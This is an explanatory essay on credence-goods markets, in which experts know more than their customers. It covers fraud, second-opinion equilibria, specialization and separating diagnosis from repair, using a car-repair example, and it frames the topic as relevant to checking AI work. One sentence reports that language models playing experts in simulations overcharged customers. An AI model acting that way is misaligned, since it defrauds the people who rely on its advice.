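# Second Opinions from Experts: Equilibrium Models and What They Imply for Checking AI Work

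## What makes an expert's advice hard to judge, and how do economists model it?

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. In the usual example, a mechanic tells a car owner that the engine needs replacing. The owner can't check this, and if she pays for a new engine and the car runs again, she still doesn't know whether topping up the oil would have fixed it. Patients face much the same problem with doctors, as do passengers with taxi drivers in an unfamiliar city.

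Customers can protect themselves by asking another expert before paying anyone. It is hard to tell how well this works because experts and customers react to each other. Experts have more reason to be honest when many customers ask around, but if experts are honest, customers have less reason to do so. Economists have modelled this loop since the 1980s. It can also arise when several reviewers, human or AI, check an AI system's work for someone who can't judge it herself.

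A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before buying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. With a credence good, she can't tell whether she got what she needed even after inspecting and using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, later attributed the problem to the customer's lack of expertise in assessing what she needs and the lower cost of having one firm do both the diagnosis and the repair. For example, a mechanic who has opened a transmission to diagnose it can repair it before closing it up. The firm that makes the diagnosis therefore also profits from the repair. Darby and Karni argued, without a formal model, that competing firms would persistently prescribe too much. But the more a firm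 prescribes, the more likely the customer is to seek a second opinion and go elsewhere, so the firm stops at the point where prescribing more would no longer raise its expected profit.

(Some economists also use "credence good" for things like organic food, where the buyer knows exactly what she wants and can't tell whether she got it. That is a different problem, since nobody there needs a diagnosis.)

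### What the customer can and cannot see

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a model meant to explain why earlier papers reached contradictory results, and most later work uses some version of it. In the model, a customer's car has either a minor problem or a major one. The major treatment fixes either problem, and the minor treatment fixes only the minor one. A working car is worth v to its owner, and a broken one is worth nothing.

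| | Car needs the minor treatment | Car needs the major treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets the minor treatment | works: v | does not work: 0 |
| Car gets the major treatment | works: v | works: v |

In three of the four cells the car runs afterward, so they look the same to the owner. If she has paid for a new engine, she may have needed the engine and got it, needed only oil but got an engine anyway, or needed oil, got oil, and been charged for an engine. Only in the top right cell can the owner tell what was wrong, because a car that still doesn't run after a minor repair must have had a major problem.

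Numbers help from here on. Let the chance of a major problem be h = 0.5. The minor treatment costs the garage cL = 100 dollars and the major treatment cH = 500. Each visit to a garage costs the owner d = 30, which covers her time and any diagnosis fee. These four numbers make up the running example. Where the value of a working car matters, take v = 1,000. (The model needs v to be more than 530, so that even an engine replacement is worth having.)

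There are three ways to cheat her:

- **Undertreatment** is carrying out the minor treatment when she needs the major one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the case of a broken cooler on which the mechanic replaces only the gasket. It may hold for a few days, and then it leaks again. The work is close to pure waste.
- **Overtreatment** is carrying out the major treatment when the minor one would do. The car runs, and 400 dollars' worth of parts and labour has gone into it for nothing.
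- **Overcharging** is carrying out the minor treatment and billing for the major one. This wastes nothing directly. It moves money from the owner to the mechanic, and the waste comes later, if fear of the bill makes people put off repairs or drive from garage to garage.

Overtreatment and overcharging begin with the same lie, that a customer with a minor problem needs the major treatment. "Exaggerated recommendation" covers both.

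### Liability, verifiability, and the freedom to leave

What the customer can prove determines which of these a mechanic will try. Liability, the assumption that an expert must deliver a repair that works, rules out undertreatment. Verifiability, the assumption that the customer can prove which treatment the expert carried out, rules out overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their paper with the folk advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in your trunk, which is an informal kind of verifiability. The part shows the owner which repair was done (the table's row) but not which one she needed (the column), unless she knows enough about engines to see whether the old part was broken.

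| Assumption in force | Cheating it rules out | Cheating that can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | minor treatment for everyone, billed as major |
| Liability only | undertreatment | overcharging |
| Verifiability only | overcharging | undertreatment or overtreatment, whichever carries the bigger profit |
| Both | undertreatment and overcharging | overtreatment |

In the "liability only" row, a mechanic could overtreat but has no reason to, because overcharging earns him more. Suppose the owner has a minor problem and has agreed to pay 500 for an engine. If the mechanic installs one, he earns 500 − 500 = 0. If he tops up the oil and bills for an engine anyway, he earns 500 − 100 = 400.

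If neither assumption holds, the mechanic does the 100-dollar repair on every car and bills for the 500-dollar one. Customers expect this, so competition pushes the price down to 100 dollars, and half the cars still don't run after the repair. The owner's expected gain from a visit is 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 − 30 = 370 dollars, compared with 670 dollars under honest service at cost. If nine cars in ten had major problems, her expected gain would be negative and the market would disappear.

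The remaining assumption, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call commitment, is that a customer must let the expert who makes a recommendation also treat her, which rules out second opinions. It is a simplification for cases such as surgery, where diagnosis is most of the work and starting again with another expert would cost too much.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the models. A badly repaired car may run for a month before it fails, and a warranty long enough to cover that failure also covers breakdowns the mechanic didn't cause. Some diseases have no sufficient treatment, and whether others respond to treatment depends partly on luck, so a failed treatment is weak evidence about the doctor.

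### When posted prices are enough

To predict what people will do in such a market, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and everyone's beliefs match what others do. If customers trust mechanics who cheat, the market is not in equilibrium because the customers' beliefs are wrong. Nor is it in equilibrium if mechanics are honest when lying would earn them more, because they would change their behaviour. An equilibrium can still be a bad or unfair outcome.

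In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's benchmark result, the prices that experts post in advance are enough to make them treat every customer correctly, even if nobody inspects their work and they act only out of self-interest. The result assumes that customers are identical, that they must stay with the first expert they visit, and that liability or verifiability (or both) holds.

Under verifiability alone, a garage favors the treatment with the higher markup, which is the price minus the cost of the treatment. A garage that posts 100 for the minor treatment and 550 for the major one earns nothing on oil and 50 on engines, so it will say that every car needs an engine. The owner can work this out from the price list, and she expects to pay 550. If the garage posts 350 and 750 instead, it earns 250 either way and has no reason to lie. The owner's expected bill, halfway between the two prices, is still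 550, so she is no worse off, but the garage now makes 250 per customer instead of 50. The extra 200 is (1 − h)(cH − cL), the average saving from no longer putting engines into cars that need oil. The garage can collect this saving only by posting prices that make its honesty believable. Competition between garages then drives the equal markups down to zero. Prices settle at 100 and 500, and the owner's expected total cost, including the visit, is 330.

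Garages that charge one hourly rate for all work come fairly close to this, and so do travel agents who earn the same margin on every booking.

With liability alone, charging a single price for every repair removes the incentive to misreport. Equal markups don't, since a mechanic who can bill 500 for a 100-dollar repair will do so. At a single price of 300, a garage makes 200 on each minor problem and loses 200 on each major one, whatever it reports, and the owner again pays 330 in all. Whether this counts as honesty depends partly on labels. A garage could instead post prices of 100 and 300 and bill everybody 300, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, count as overcharging with efficient repairs. In the simulations of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models playing the experts also overcharged under liability alone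 unless the researchers had given them a dislike of inequality.

Under both assumptions, a markup on the major treatment no higher than on the minor one is enough to remove the expert's incentive to overtreat. A taxi ride roughly fits this case. The meter lets the passenger verify the route, and the passenger pays on arrival, so the remaining worry is an unnecessary detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride makes many short trips more attractive to the driver than one long one.

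Judging by its assumptions, the verifiability half of the benchmark looks weaker than the liability half. When markups are equal, the mechanic is indifferent between the right treatment and the wrong one, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he then picks the right one. A mild distaste for cheating would also lead him to pick it. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a mild dislike of the customer would lead him to pick the wrong one, whereas liability works even with spiteful sellers. The customer must also know what each treatment costs the garage, or she can't tell that the markups are equal. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger (2016) in which garages differ in their costs and customers can't tell which kind they face. Garages are then no longer fully honest, because one kind gains by copying the other's price list. In a laboratory market with 936 students,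 Dulleck and colleagues found that liability helped a great deal and verifiability hardly at all.

### Where second opinions come in

Now let the customer leave after the first diagnosis. If treatment is verifiable and garages post 100 and 500, this changes nothing. An owner who hears "engine" expects that a second garage would find the same fault and ask the same 500. She would spend another 30 to learn nothing, so she stays. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the honest equilibrium survives without the commitment assumption, and that it remains the only one. (This isn't true of every verifiable market. In a later model by Fong and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarize, verifiability without liability can end with everyone getting the major treatment once customers are free to refuse.)

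The single price of 300 is harder to sustain. Owners with minor problems help pay for other people's major repairs, so once they can walk away, a rival can attract them by offering only minor repairs at a lower price. This is how experts come to specialize. The single price is safe from such rivals only if a visit costs more than (1 − h)(cH − cL). In the running example, that threshold is 200 and a visit costs only d = 30, so the single price is not safe.

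So with flexible prices and identical customers, second opinions matter mainly when treatment is not verifiable, the expert is liable, and another visit costs little. Most second-opinion models make these assumptions, often without stating them. Liu and Moriya (2025) state them in *Search in Credence Goods Markets* and say that they are following the literature. Most of these models are therefore about overcharging, even when the motivating example is unnecessary surgery. No patient in the models gets a needless operation. An overcharged patient gets the small operation but is billed for the large one, and the waste consists of extra visits, each of which costs d.

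Second opinions can matter even with both liability and verifiability. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Mimra and colleagues (2016) in which the experimenters fixed prices so that the major treatment was more profitable. Sellers couldn't equalize their markups, and second opinions helped against overtreatment. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) left out the temptation to exaggerate and studied whether experts do the unseen work of diagnosis.

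Modeling second opinions also requires the idea of a mixed strategy, in which people choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Consider a market with liability but no verifiability, where prices are fixed and a mechanic earns most by billing a minor repair as a major one. Mechanics can't all be honest in equilibrium, because customers would then accept every recommendation and lying would be profitable. They can all be dishonest, though. If every mechanic recommends the major treatment to everyone, a second visit wastes money, so customers accept the first recommendation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, describing a model by Sülzle and Wambach (2005), call this the "full-fraud" equilibrium. Customers in that model seek second opinions only in mixed-strategy equilibria. People choose at random only when the actions pay equally well. Suppose the posted prices in this market are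 150 and 500. A mechanic who tells an owner with a minor problem the truth earns a sure 50. If he exaggerates, he earns 400 if she accepts and nothing if she leaves. He should therefore always exaggerate if owners accept more than one time in eight, and never if they accept less often. At exactly one in eight, both actions earn the same on average, so he may as well exaggerate to some customers and tell the rest the truth.

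In the model, w is the probability that an expert exaggerates to a customer with a minor problem, and a is the probability that a customer accepts when the first expert she visits recommends the major treatment. Each probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its options, which are exaggerating or being honest for the expert and accepting or seeking a second opinion for the customer. No one has to choose at random. If customers differ a little in how much they mind another trip, each can make a definite choice, and the only randomness is in which customer walks in.

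## Why does the threat of a second opinion reduce exaggeration but not end it?

Garages can't all be honest in equilibrium, because owners who trusted them would stop checking, and lying would then be profitable. Liu and Moriya credit this puzzle to a 1993 paper by the economist Asher Wolinsky and stress that it arises even when second opinions are cheap. If a second opinion cost one cent, owners who trusted every garage would still have no reason to get one.

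The market again has liability, no verifiability and fixed prices. Fixed prices are realistic in medicine. Sülzle and Wambach (2002) point out in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods* that lobbyists and the government negotiate doctors' fees centrally in many countries. Fixed prices are less realistic for garages, and where garages set their own prices, a rival that offers only minor repairs can overturn the results below. For now, every garage charges pL = 200 for the minor treatment and pH = 500 for the major one, and the other numbers in the running example stay the same. A garage then earns 100 on an honest minor repair, nothing on a genuine major one, and 400 when it bills a minor repair as a major one.

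### How often garages exaggerate and owners check

*Honesty in a Model of Strategic Information Transmission* (Pitchik and Schotter, 1987) described an equilibrium in which experts sometimes exaggerate and customers sometimes check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer restate it with explicit prices and costs. In their version, an owner visits at most two garages, and a garage can't tell whether she has already been to another. The equilibrium requires one condition to hold for owners and one for garages.

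An owner whose first garage has just said "engine" can pay 500 for the repair or spend another d = 30 on a second visit. The second visit saves her pH − pL = 300 on the repair only if her problem is minor and the second garage says so.

Let m be the chance that her problem is minor, given what she has just heard. Of every 100 owners, 50 have a major problem, and all of them hear "engine" (no garage will do a 500-dollar job for 200). The other 50 have a minor problem, and 50w of them hear "engine" too. So m is 50w out of 50 + 50w, or in general

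m = (1 − h)w / (h + (1 − h)w).

The second garage tells an owner with a minor problem the truth with probability 1 − w. She is therefore indifferent between paying and leaving when the cost of the trip equals the expected saving:

d = m(1 − w)(pH − pL).

Now take a garage that has just diagnosed a minor problem. The truth earns pL − cL = 100 for sure, since nobody turns down the cheap repair. A lie earns pH − cL = 400 if the owner accepts and nothing if she leaves. An owner on her first visit accepts with probability a. An owner on her second visit always accepts, because she has now heard "engine" twice and probably does need one. For every minor-problem owner on a first visit there are w(1 − a) on a second visit, namely those who heard a lie at their first garage and left. The garage can't tell which kind it is facing, so it is indifferent when

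pL − cL = (pH − cL) × [a + w(1 − a)] / [1 + w(1 − a)].

The fraction on the right is the overall chance of getting away with the lie. (The one-in-eight calculation earlier left out owners on their second visit. They make lying safer, so first-time visitors have to accept less often to keep garages indifferent.)

Dulleck and Kerschbamer state both conditions only in symbols, so the figures from here on come from applying them to the running example. With h = 0.5, the owner's condition becomes 30 = 300w(1 − w)/(1 + w), or w² − 0.9w + 0.1 = 0. The smaller solution is w ≈ 0.13, and the garage's condition then gives a ≈ 0.17. Garages exaggerate to about 13 percent of the owners they see with minor problems, and about one owner in six accepts the first "engine" diagnosis she hears.

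Counting the visits confirms this. Of 100 owners with minor problems, 13 hear "engine" at the first garage and about 11 of them go to a second, so garages see 111 minor-problem visits. If a garage lied on every such visit, the lie would succeed on about 17 of the first visits and all 11 of the second ones. That is 28 out of 111, or about one in four. A successful lie earns 400 dollars, so lying earns about 100 dollars per visit on average, the same as telling the truth. No owner wants a third opinion, because after two garages have said "engine", the chance that the problem is minor is below 2 percent, and another visit would save the owner only about 4 dollars on average.

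If owners had to stay with the first garage, lying would always be profitable. Because they can leave, exaggeration is much rarer, and fewer than 4 percent of owners with minor problems end up paying for an engine. But the checking that keeps this number down is expensive. About 47 percent of all owners make a second trip, and most of them have a major problem and get the same diagnosis again. Only one second opinion in ten saves the owner any money. The rate has to be about that high because a trip costs 30 and a successful one saves 300. If garages lied less, second opinions would succeed less often than that, owners would stop buying them, and lying would become profitable again.

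If d halves to 15, one success in twenty is enough to make checking worthwhile, and w falls to about 0.06. Owners also accept the first "engine" slightly more often (a rises to about 0.22), even though checking has become cheaper.

In an equilibrium like this, each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs, which leads to some odd predictions. Suppose a regulator cuts the price of the minor treatment from 200 to 150 dollars. Then w falls from 0.13 to about 0.11, even though a lie now adds 350 dollars to the bill instead of 300. Owners have more to gain from catching a lie, so a lower rate of lying is enough to keep them checking, and they now accept the first "engine" only about 4 percent of the time. Colombo and Ursino (2020), in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns*, trace this result to Pitchik and Schotter, who also showed that experts are more honest when major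 problems are rarer. With h = 0.3 instead of 0.5, for example, w drops to about 0.05. Relying on the price result would be risky for a regulator, because it requires owners to work out the new odds and check nearly every time. Colombo and Ursino also suspect that a bigger reward for lying would leave fewer honest experts to begin with.

### The equilibrium in which every garage exaggerates

The full-fraud equilibrium also exists at these prices. In it, owners accept the first "engine" diagnosis they hear, so a garage that told the truth would earn 100 instead of 400.

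A second opinion is worth nothing when w is zero, because the first garage told the truth, or when w is one, because the first garage may well have lied but the second won't reveal it. In the running example, the expected saving from a second visit rises from zero to a peak of about 51 dollars at w ≈ 0.41, then falls back to zero. If a visit cost more than that peak, no owner would ever check, and constant exaggeration would be the only equilibrium. Colombo and Ursino show that, in general, customers will never check unless d/(pH − pL) is below (1 − √h)/(1 + √h), which is about 0.17 when h = 0.5.

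There is a third equilibrium between these two, at w = 1/3. The owner's condition has a second solution, w ≈ 0.77, but it isn't an equilibrium because garages would meet so many owners on their second visit that they would want to lie every time. Sülzle and Wambach explain that in cases like this, the market can instead settle where nobody accepts a first major recommendation. At w = 1/3, a quarter of the minor-problem owners who drive in are on their second visit and will accept anything, which is just enough to make lying as profitable as honesty.

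| Equilibrium at prices 200 and 500 | w | a | Minor-problem owners who pay for a major repair | Owners who make a second visit | Average total cost to an owner, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional exaggeration | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4% | 47% | 399 |
| Frequent exaggeration | 0.33 | 0 | 11% | 67% | 417 |
| Constant exaggeration | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 530 |

If garages were honest, the average cost would be 380, so owners do best in the first row and far worse in the last. But by economists' usual measure, the last row is the most efficient of the three, as Sülzle and Wambach note, because second visits are the only waste and no owner in that row makes one. This holds only if every owner still finds the repair worth buying at the higher price.

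The conditions above don't determine which row to expect, and Colombo and Ursino choose to study the most honest equilibrium. There is some reason to worry about the last row. Both sides in the first row are indifferent, so they have no positive reason to keep behaving as the equilibrium requires, whereas everyone in the last row strictly prefers what they are doing. A few garages turning honest wouldn't change that, provided owners couldn't tell which ones they were. An owner gains from checking only once w drops below 0.77, and for that almost a quarter of the garages would have to stop lying.

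### When customers have another reason to look around

In the original puzzle, honesty fails because customers who trust their experts never make a second visit. Chiu and Karni study a market where they sometimes do. Two garages charge the same hourly rate and can see each other's queues, but a car owner learns how long a garage's queue is only when she arrives. Owners also differ in how much they mind waiting and how much they mind making another trip, and garages can't observe either. So even if both garages are honest, some owners will leave a busy one in the hope that the other is free.

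Chiu and Karni prove that there is still no equilibrium without fraud. Suppose there were one, and that one garage is idle while the other has a long queue. An owner who comes to the idle garage first will stay, because she trusts its diagnosis and can't find a shorter queue. If the idle garage exaggerates, an owner who comes from the busy one will hear two different diagnoses, but she will go back only if the extra hours of work bother her more than the queue does. When the queue is long enough, the idle garage loses few customers by exaggerating and makes more money than it would by being honest, so honesty can't be an equilibrium.

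The theorem rules out *complete* honesty but does not determine how much garages exaggerate. If neither garage ever has a queue, Chiu and Karni find an equilibrium in which both prescribe the maximum amount of work to everyone and no customer seeks a second opinion, as in the last row of the table.

(Liu and Moriya find that honesty can survive at fixed prices when customers shop around for an expert who suits them personally. The difference seems to lie in what the expert knows. A garage in Chiu and Karni's market can see that it is idle while its rival is busy, whereas an expert in Liu and Moriya's can't see how well he suits the customer in front of him.)

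### What customers believe about experts' honesty

The models so far assume that every expert will lie when lying is profitable. Colombo and Ursino add some experts who never lie. Customers and experts share a belief about what share of experts are honest, and that belief may be wrong. Colombo and Ursino then ask whether a government that learns the true share should publish it, assuming that publishing costs nothing and that everyone believes the announcement.

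The answer would be yes if only the customer's own decision mattered, since better information can't hurt someone who is choosing alone. But dishonest experts adjust to what customers believe. Colombo and Ursino model overtreatment in a market where customers can verify the treatment, but the condition that makes a customer indifferent has the same form as before, so the running example still applies.

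Each dishonest garage exaggerates more often when owners believe more garages are honest. Owners are indifferent about checking when they expect garages as a group to exaggerate to 13 percent of owners with minor problems. If owners think no garage is honest, each garage exaggerates to 13 percent of these owners, but if they think half are honest, each dishonest garage can exaggerate to 26 percent without making owners more suspicious.

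Suppose that 60 percent of garages are honest but everyone believes the figure is 20 percent. Dishonest garages, facing wary customers, exaggerate about 16 percent of the time. Since they make up only 40 percent of garages, the overall rate is about 6.5 percent. If the government then announces the true figure, dishonest garages can exaggerate about 32 percent of the time, and the overall rate doubles to 13 percent. The average owner's total cost rises from about 395 dollars to 399. Her mistaken pessimism had led her to buy too many second opinions, but the lower rate of exaggeration saved her more than the extra opinions cost.

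Taken literally, this means a government should want people to believe that all experts are dishonest. Colombo and Ursino find that conclusion too stark, and they relax an assumption behind it, that an expert never knows whether he is giving a second opinion. A doctor may be able to tell from how a patient describes her illness, or from a shared database. A dishonest expert who knows he is second will always exaggerate, because he knows the customer will accept.

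If the second expert always knows that it is giving a second opinion, only an honest one is worth visiting, so too much pessimism about honesty can increase exaggeration. In the running example, owners who believe that fewer than about 23 percent of garages are honest don't bother with a second visit, and those who believe that more than about 87 percent are honest trust the first garage. In both cases every dishonest garage exaggerates every time. Dishonest garages exaggerate least when owners believe that 55 percent of garages are honest, but even then they do so on about half of first visits by owners with minor problems. If owners believe that half of garages are honest when only 20 percent are, a campaign that reveals the true share will convince them that second opinions aren't worth seeking, and dishonest garages will go from exaggerating on half of those first visits to exaggerating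 on all of them.

A campaign can therefore backfire whether the news is good or bad. In Colombo and Ursino's model, publishing the truth helps, roughly speaking, if the truth is closer than the current belief to the belief that keeps experts most honest. This rule holds whether the government cares about experts' honesty or customers' welfare. How wrong people are does not affect whether the government should correct them.

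All of this requires dishonest experts to know what customers believe and adjust their lying to match, and there is little evidence that they do. Colombo and Ursino fit their model to laboratory data from Mimra and colleagues. Sellers who knew they were giving a second opinion overtreated in 58 percent of cases. Purely selfish sellers would have done so every time, so Colombo and Ursino infer that about 42 percent of sellers were honest. To match the overtreatment rate in another session, they have to assume that participants believed 91 percent of sellers were honest. Nobody measured those beliefs, and fitting a free parameter to a single number is a weak test of the model.

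Colombo and Ursino also discuss a real case from 1984, when newspapers and other media in the Swiss canton of Ticino reported that surgeons there were performing suspiciously many hysterectomies. The canton's rate had been almost double that of the English West Midlands. After this media campaign began, and during the following year, the rate fell by 25.8 percent, while in the canton of Bern, which had no campaign, it rose by 1 percent. Colombo and Ursino interpret this as evidence that patients had trusted their doctors too much and that correcting this made doctors more careful. That is possible, but one daily newspaper also advised women to get a second opinion, so the campaign may have worked by sending more patients to a second doctor, whether or not it changed their trust in the first.

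## Why do some experts end up selling only minor or only major repairs?

Garages can keep exaggerating occasionally only if none of them can change its prices. In a market where every garage charges 200 dollars for a minor repair and 500 for a major one, and garages occasionally exaggerate, the average owner spends 399 dollars in all. One garage could then post new prices of 205 dollars for a minor repair and 600 for a major one.

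Nobody will ever pay the 600, because an owner who hears "engine" at this garage can drive to any other and get one for 530, including the trip. So the garage can't profit from saying "engine" to an owner with a minor problem, since she would leave and it would lose the 105 dollars it earns on a minor repair. Liability also stops it from selling an oil change to an owner who needs an engine. Owners can work this out from the price list, so this is the only garage in town whose diagnosis they can trust. Going there first costs an owner 30 + 0.5 × 205 + 0.5 × 530 = 397.50 dollars on average, which is slightly less than 399, even though the garage charges more for a minor repair than anyone else.

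Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a garage that can set its prices freely can always break the occasional-exaggeration equilibrium in this way, even with only one competitor. The same approach also breaks the equilibrium in which every garage always exaggerates. Owners in that equilibrium spend 530 dollars, so a garage with a believable price list could attract all of them with any minor price below 470.

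The garage is believable because its price for major repairs is high. If a regulator capped that price at 530 dollars, owners might accept an "engine" diagnosis from this garage too, and it would again have a reason to lie. A cap meant to protect customers could therefore keep exaggeration going, unless garages can announce that they don't repair engines.

### The specialization equilibrium

Other garages will copy the one that wins all the customers, and competition between them pushes the minor price down to its cost of 100 dollars. Garages that still sell engines now see only owners who need one, and they charge 500. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that customers' search can lead experts to specialize like this. In the version that Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove, there are at least four garages, so that each kind has a competitor:

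- Cheap garages charge cL = 100 for the minor treatment and more than cH + d = 530 for the major one. They diagnose honestly.
- Expensive garages charge cH = 500 for the major treatment and recommend it to everyone.
- Owners go to a cheap garage first. If they hear "minor", they pay 100. If they hear "major", they leave and have an expensive garage do the work.

An owner's expected total cost is

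d + (1 − h)cL + h(cH + d) = 30 + 50 + 265 = 345 dollars.

Nobody in this market pays for the wrong repair. An expensive garage would charge 500 dollars to an owner who only needed oil, but such owners never go there. The cheap garage repairs minor problems and diagnoses major ones, which it never repairs. Garages therefore specialize by level of treatment, and the same garage still diagnoses and repairs each minor problem. The owner of a car with a major problem pays another 30 dollars for her second visit, which isn't really a second opinion because she already knows what is wrong.

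At a price of exactly 100, a cheap garage earns nothing on a minor repair, so it would lose nothing by lying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume, as they do elsewhere, that an indifferent expert gives the right advice. Even a small margin on the minor repair would give the garage a reason to be honest.

The equilibrium depends on liability. Without it, a garage that sells only minor repairs would change the oil in cars with dead engines. Customers must also be unable to verify which repair they received. If they could, prices of 100 and 500 would keep a single garage honest about both repairs.

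Wolinsky's example, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat, is car repair. Backyard garages specialize in minor repairs, certified dealers offer the whole range, and some customers try a backyard garage first. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suppose that these customers are those whose time is worth less. The example fits the model only loosely, because the dealers in the model have no minor repairs left to do.

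### Why one price for everything loses

If every garage repaired any car for 300 dollars, owners would spend an average of 330 dollars each, 15 less than in the specialized market. The difference is h × d, the chance of needing a second trip times the cost of that trip.

Suppose garages start out with this single price, and a newcomer offers only minor repairs. An owner who tries the newcomer first has an even chance of getting her repair there for less than 300 dollars. Otherwise she wastes a 30-dollar trip and then pays 300 at an ordinary garage. On average she saves money if the newcomer charges less than 270. A minor repair costs him 100, so he can undercut the other garages and still earn up to 170 on each repair. The ordinary garages are left with the owners who need engines, and lose 200 on each of them until they raise their price to 500.

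In symbols, the most that the newcomer can charge is

cL + h[(cH − cL) − d/(1 − h)].

This is more than his cost cL only if d < (1 − h)(cH − cL), which is Wolinsky's condition for specialization in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version. Under a single price, owners with minor problems overpay by h(cH − cL), or 200 dollars here, to subsidize engine work. A garage that did only minor repairs and charged its cost would save an owner that amount with probability 1 − h and waste the owner's trip with probability h. Trying that garage first is worthwhile if the expected loss, hd, is less than the expected saving, (1 − h)h(cH − cL). Dividing both sides by h gives the condition.

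| Chance of a major problem, h | Single price that covers costs | Most a minor-only garage can charge | Specialization if a visit costs less than | Cost of duplicated visits per owner when d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 | 137 | 360 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 270 | 200 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 460 | 190 | 40 | 27 |

If 95 percent of cars had major problems, the threshold would fall to 20 dollars. A 30-dollar visit would then be enough to sustain the single price, because hardly anyone would gain from trying the cheap garage.

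A garage that fixes everything at one price can't win the market back, even though owners in the specialized market overpay by 15 dollars. If a garage offered to fix anything for 310 dollars, an owner who went straight there would spend 340 instead of 345, and the garage would make 10 dollars per car. But she would do better to go to a cheap garage first and come to this one only for an engine, which would cost her 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 340 = 250 dollars on average. The garage would then get only engines and lose 190 dollars on each. Owners would come to it first only if its price were below cL + hd/(1 − h) = 130 dollars, and it needs 300 to break even. All owners would be better off if none of them could leave after the diagnosis, but each of them gains by leaving.

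The garages in this version must repair every car they diagnose and charge the posted price, even at a loss. In Wolinsky's model, an expert can turn the customer away after the diagnosis. No garage would then install a 500-dollar engine for 300 dollars, so a single price that covers both repairs has to be at least 500. The alternative to specialization now costs owners 530 dollars instead of 330, so they will accept a much more expensive second trip to avoid it. The condition becomes d < (1 − h)(cH − cL)/h, or 400 dollars in the running example. Specialization therefore costs owners 15 dollars more than a flat price if garages must honor that price, but 185 dollars less if garages can refuse a repair.

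According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Wolinsky showed that only specialization equilibria survive when prices are set freely and many experts compete, given a restriction on what customers believe. He thought exaggeration might last where few experts compete.

### Reputation, when another visit costs too much

When visits are expensive, customers can't discipline experts by walking out, and Wolinsky argues that reputation is then more likely to do the job. The working version of his paper, Wolinsky (1991), connects this to how experts bill. If visits are cheap and diagnoses accurate, experts tend to give binding estimates in advance and customers shop around. Otherwise customers get the bill after the work is done, and what restrains the expert is the fear of losing his good name. (Accuracy matters partly because search tends to raise prices when experts make honest mistakes.)

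At prices of 200 and 500 dollars, a successful lie adds 300 dollars to today's profit, while a regular customer is worth about 50 dollars a visit to an honest garage. Lying is therefore profitable unless it makes the garage lose at least six future visits. A taxi company with a fleet can easily threaten to take that much business elsewhere, but a tourist passing through has no future visits to withhold.

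The customer also never finds out whether a mechanic who recommended a new engine was lying. She can only come back less often after hearing that recommendation, which punishes honest garages that happen to see a lot of worn-out engines. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite work by Ely and Välimäki (2003) on "bad reputation", in which this effect ruins the market. A good mechanic avoids recommending new engines even for cars that need them, because he doesn't want to look dishonest, and customers who expect this stop coming.

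### Advisers who don't do the repair

*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) suggests that the simplest way to keep experts honest may be to have one expert diagnose and another repair. An adviser who sells no repairs earns the same whatever he finds, so he has no reason to exaggerate. The owner then knows what she needs and can shop for it as she would for an ordinary good, and the repairer is allowed to fix only what the adviser has diagnosed.

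Separating diagnosis from repair works as long as the adviser and the garage don't collude. A garage that bills 500 dollars for a 100-dollar repair gains 400 dollars, which it can share with whoever sent the customer. Separation also costs more when diagnosis and repair overlap. Having a doctor prescribe a drug and a pharmacist sell it duplicates little work, but two mechanics would each have to open the same transmission. In the running example, every owner would make two trips if the adviser were separate, and the average cost would be 360 dollars (if both trips cost the full 30). The average cost in the specialized market is 345 dollars, because only the owners who need engines have to go to a second firm.

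Separating diagnosis from treatment, where feasible, can solve problems besides exaggeration. Matthias Dahm and a co-author study contracts in which the customer can't see the expert's effort and can base pay only on her own impression of whether the treatment worked. They find that the best possible outcome is always attainable if one expert can diagnose and another treat.

A diagnostician's incentives depend on which repairs he sells. A garage that sells only minor repairs is trustworthy because it gains nothing from diagnosing a major problem. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2020) models the reverse case, in which a single expert controls both diagnosis and major treatments but competes with other firms on minor ones. Overtreatment can then return.

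### Who pays for the diagnosis

So far the cost of a visit has included any diagnosis fee, so a cheap garage gets paid for looking at cars it won't repair. This is harder to sustain if the customer can't see whether the expert examined the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007) study this case in *Experts vs. Discounters*. In their model, experts can diagnose at a cost, and they compete with discounters who sell whatever the customer asks for without a diagnosis. Customers can verify which treatment they got and whether it worked.

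Suppose a diagnosis costs the expert k = 20 dollars, and the 30 dollars per visit is now purely the owner's time and travel. An expert could skip the diagnosis and recommend an engine to everyone, since an engine always works. He will do the diagnosis only if the extra profit on minor repairs makes up for its cost:

(1 − h) × (markup on minor − markup on major) ≥ k.

A diagnosis fee doesn't help here, since the expert would collect it whether or not he did the diagnosis. Competition pushes the fee and the markup on engines down to zero, and the markup on minor repairs to k/(1 − h) = 40 dollars. He also has to promise compensation, at least 80 dollars in this example, if a minor repair fails. Otherwise he could skip the diagnosis and recommend the minor repair to everyone.

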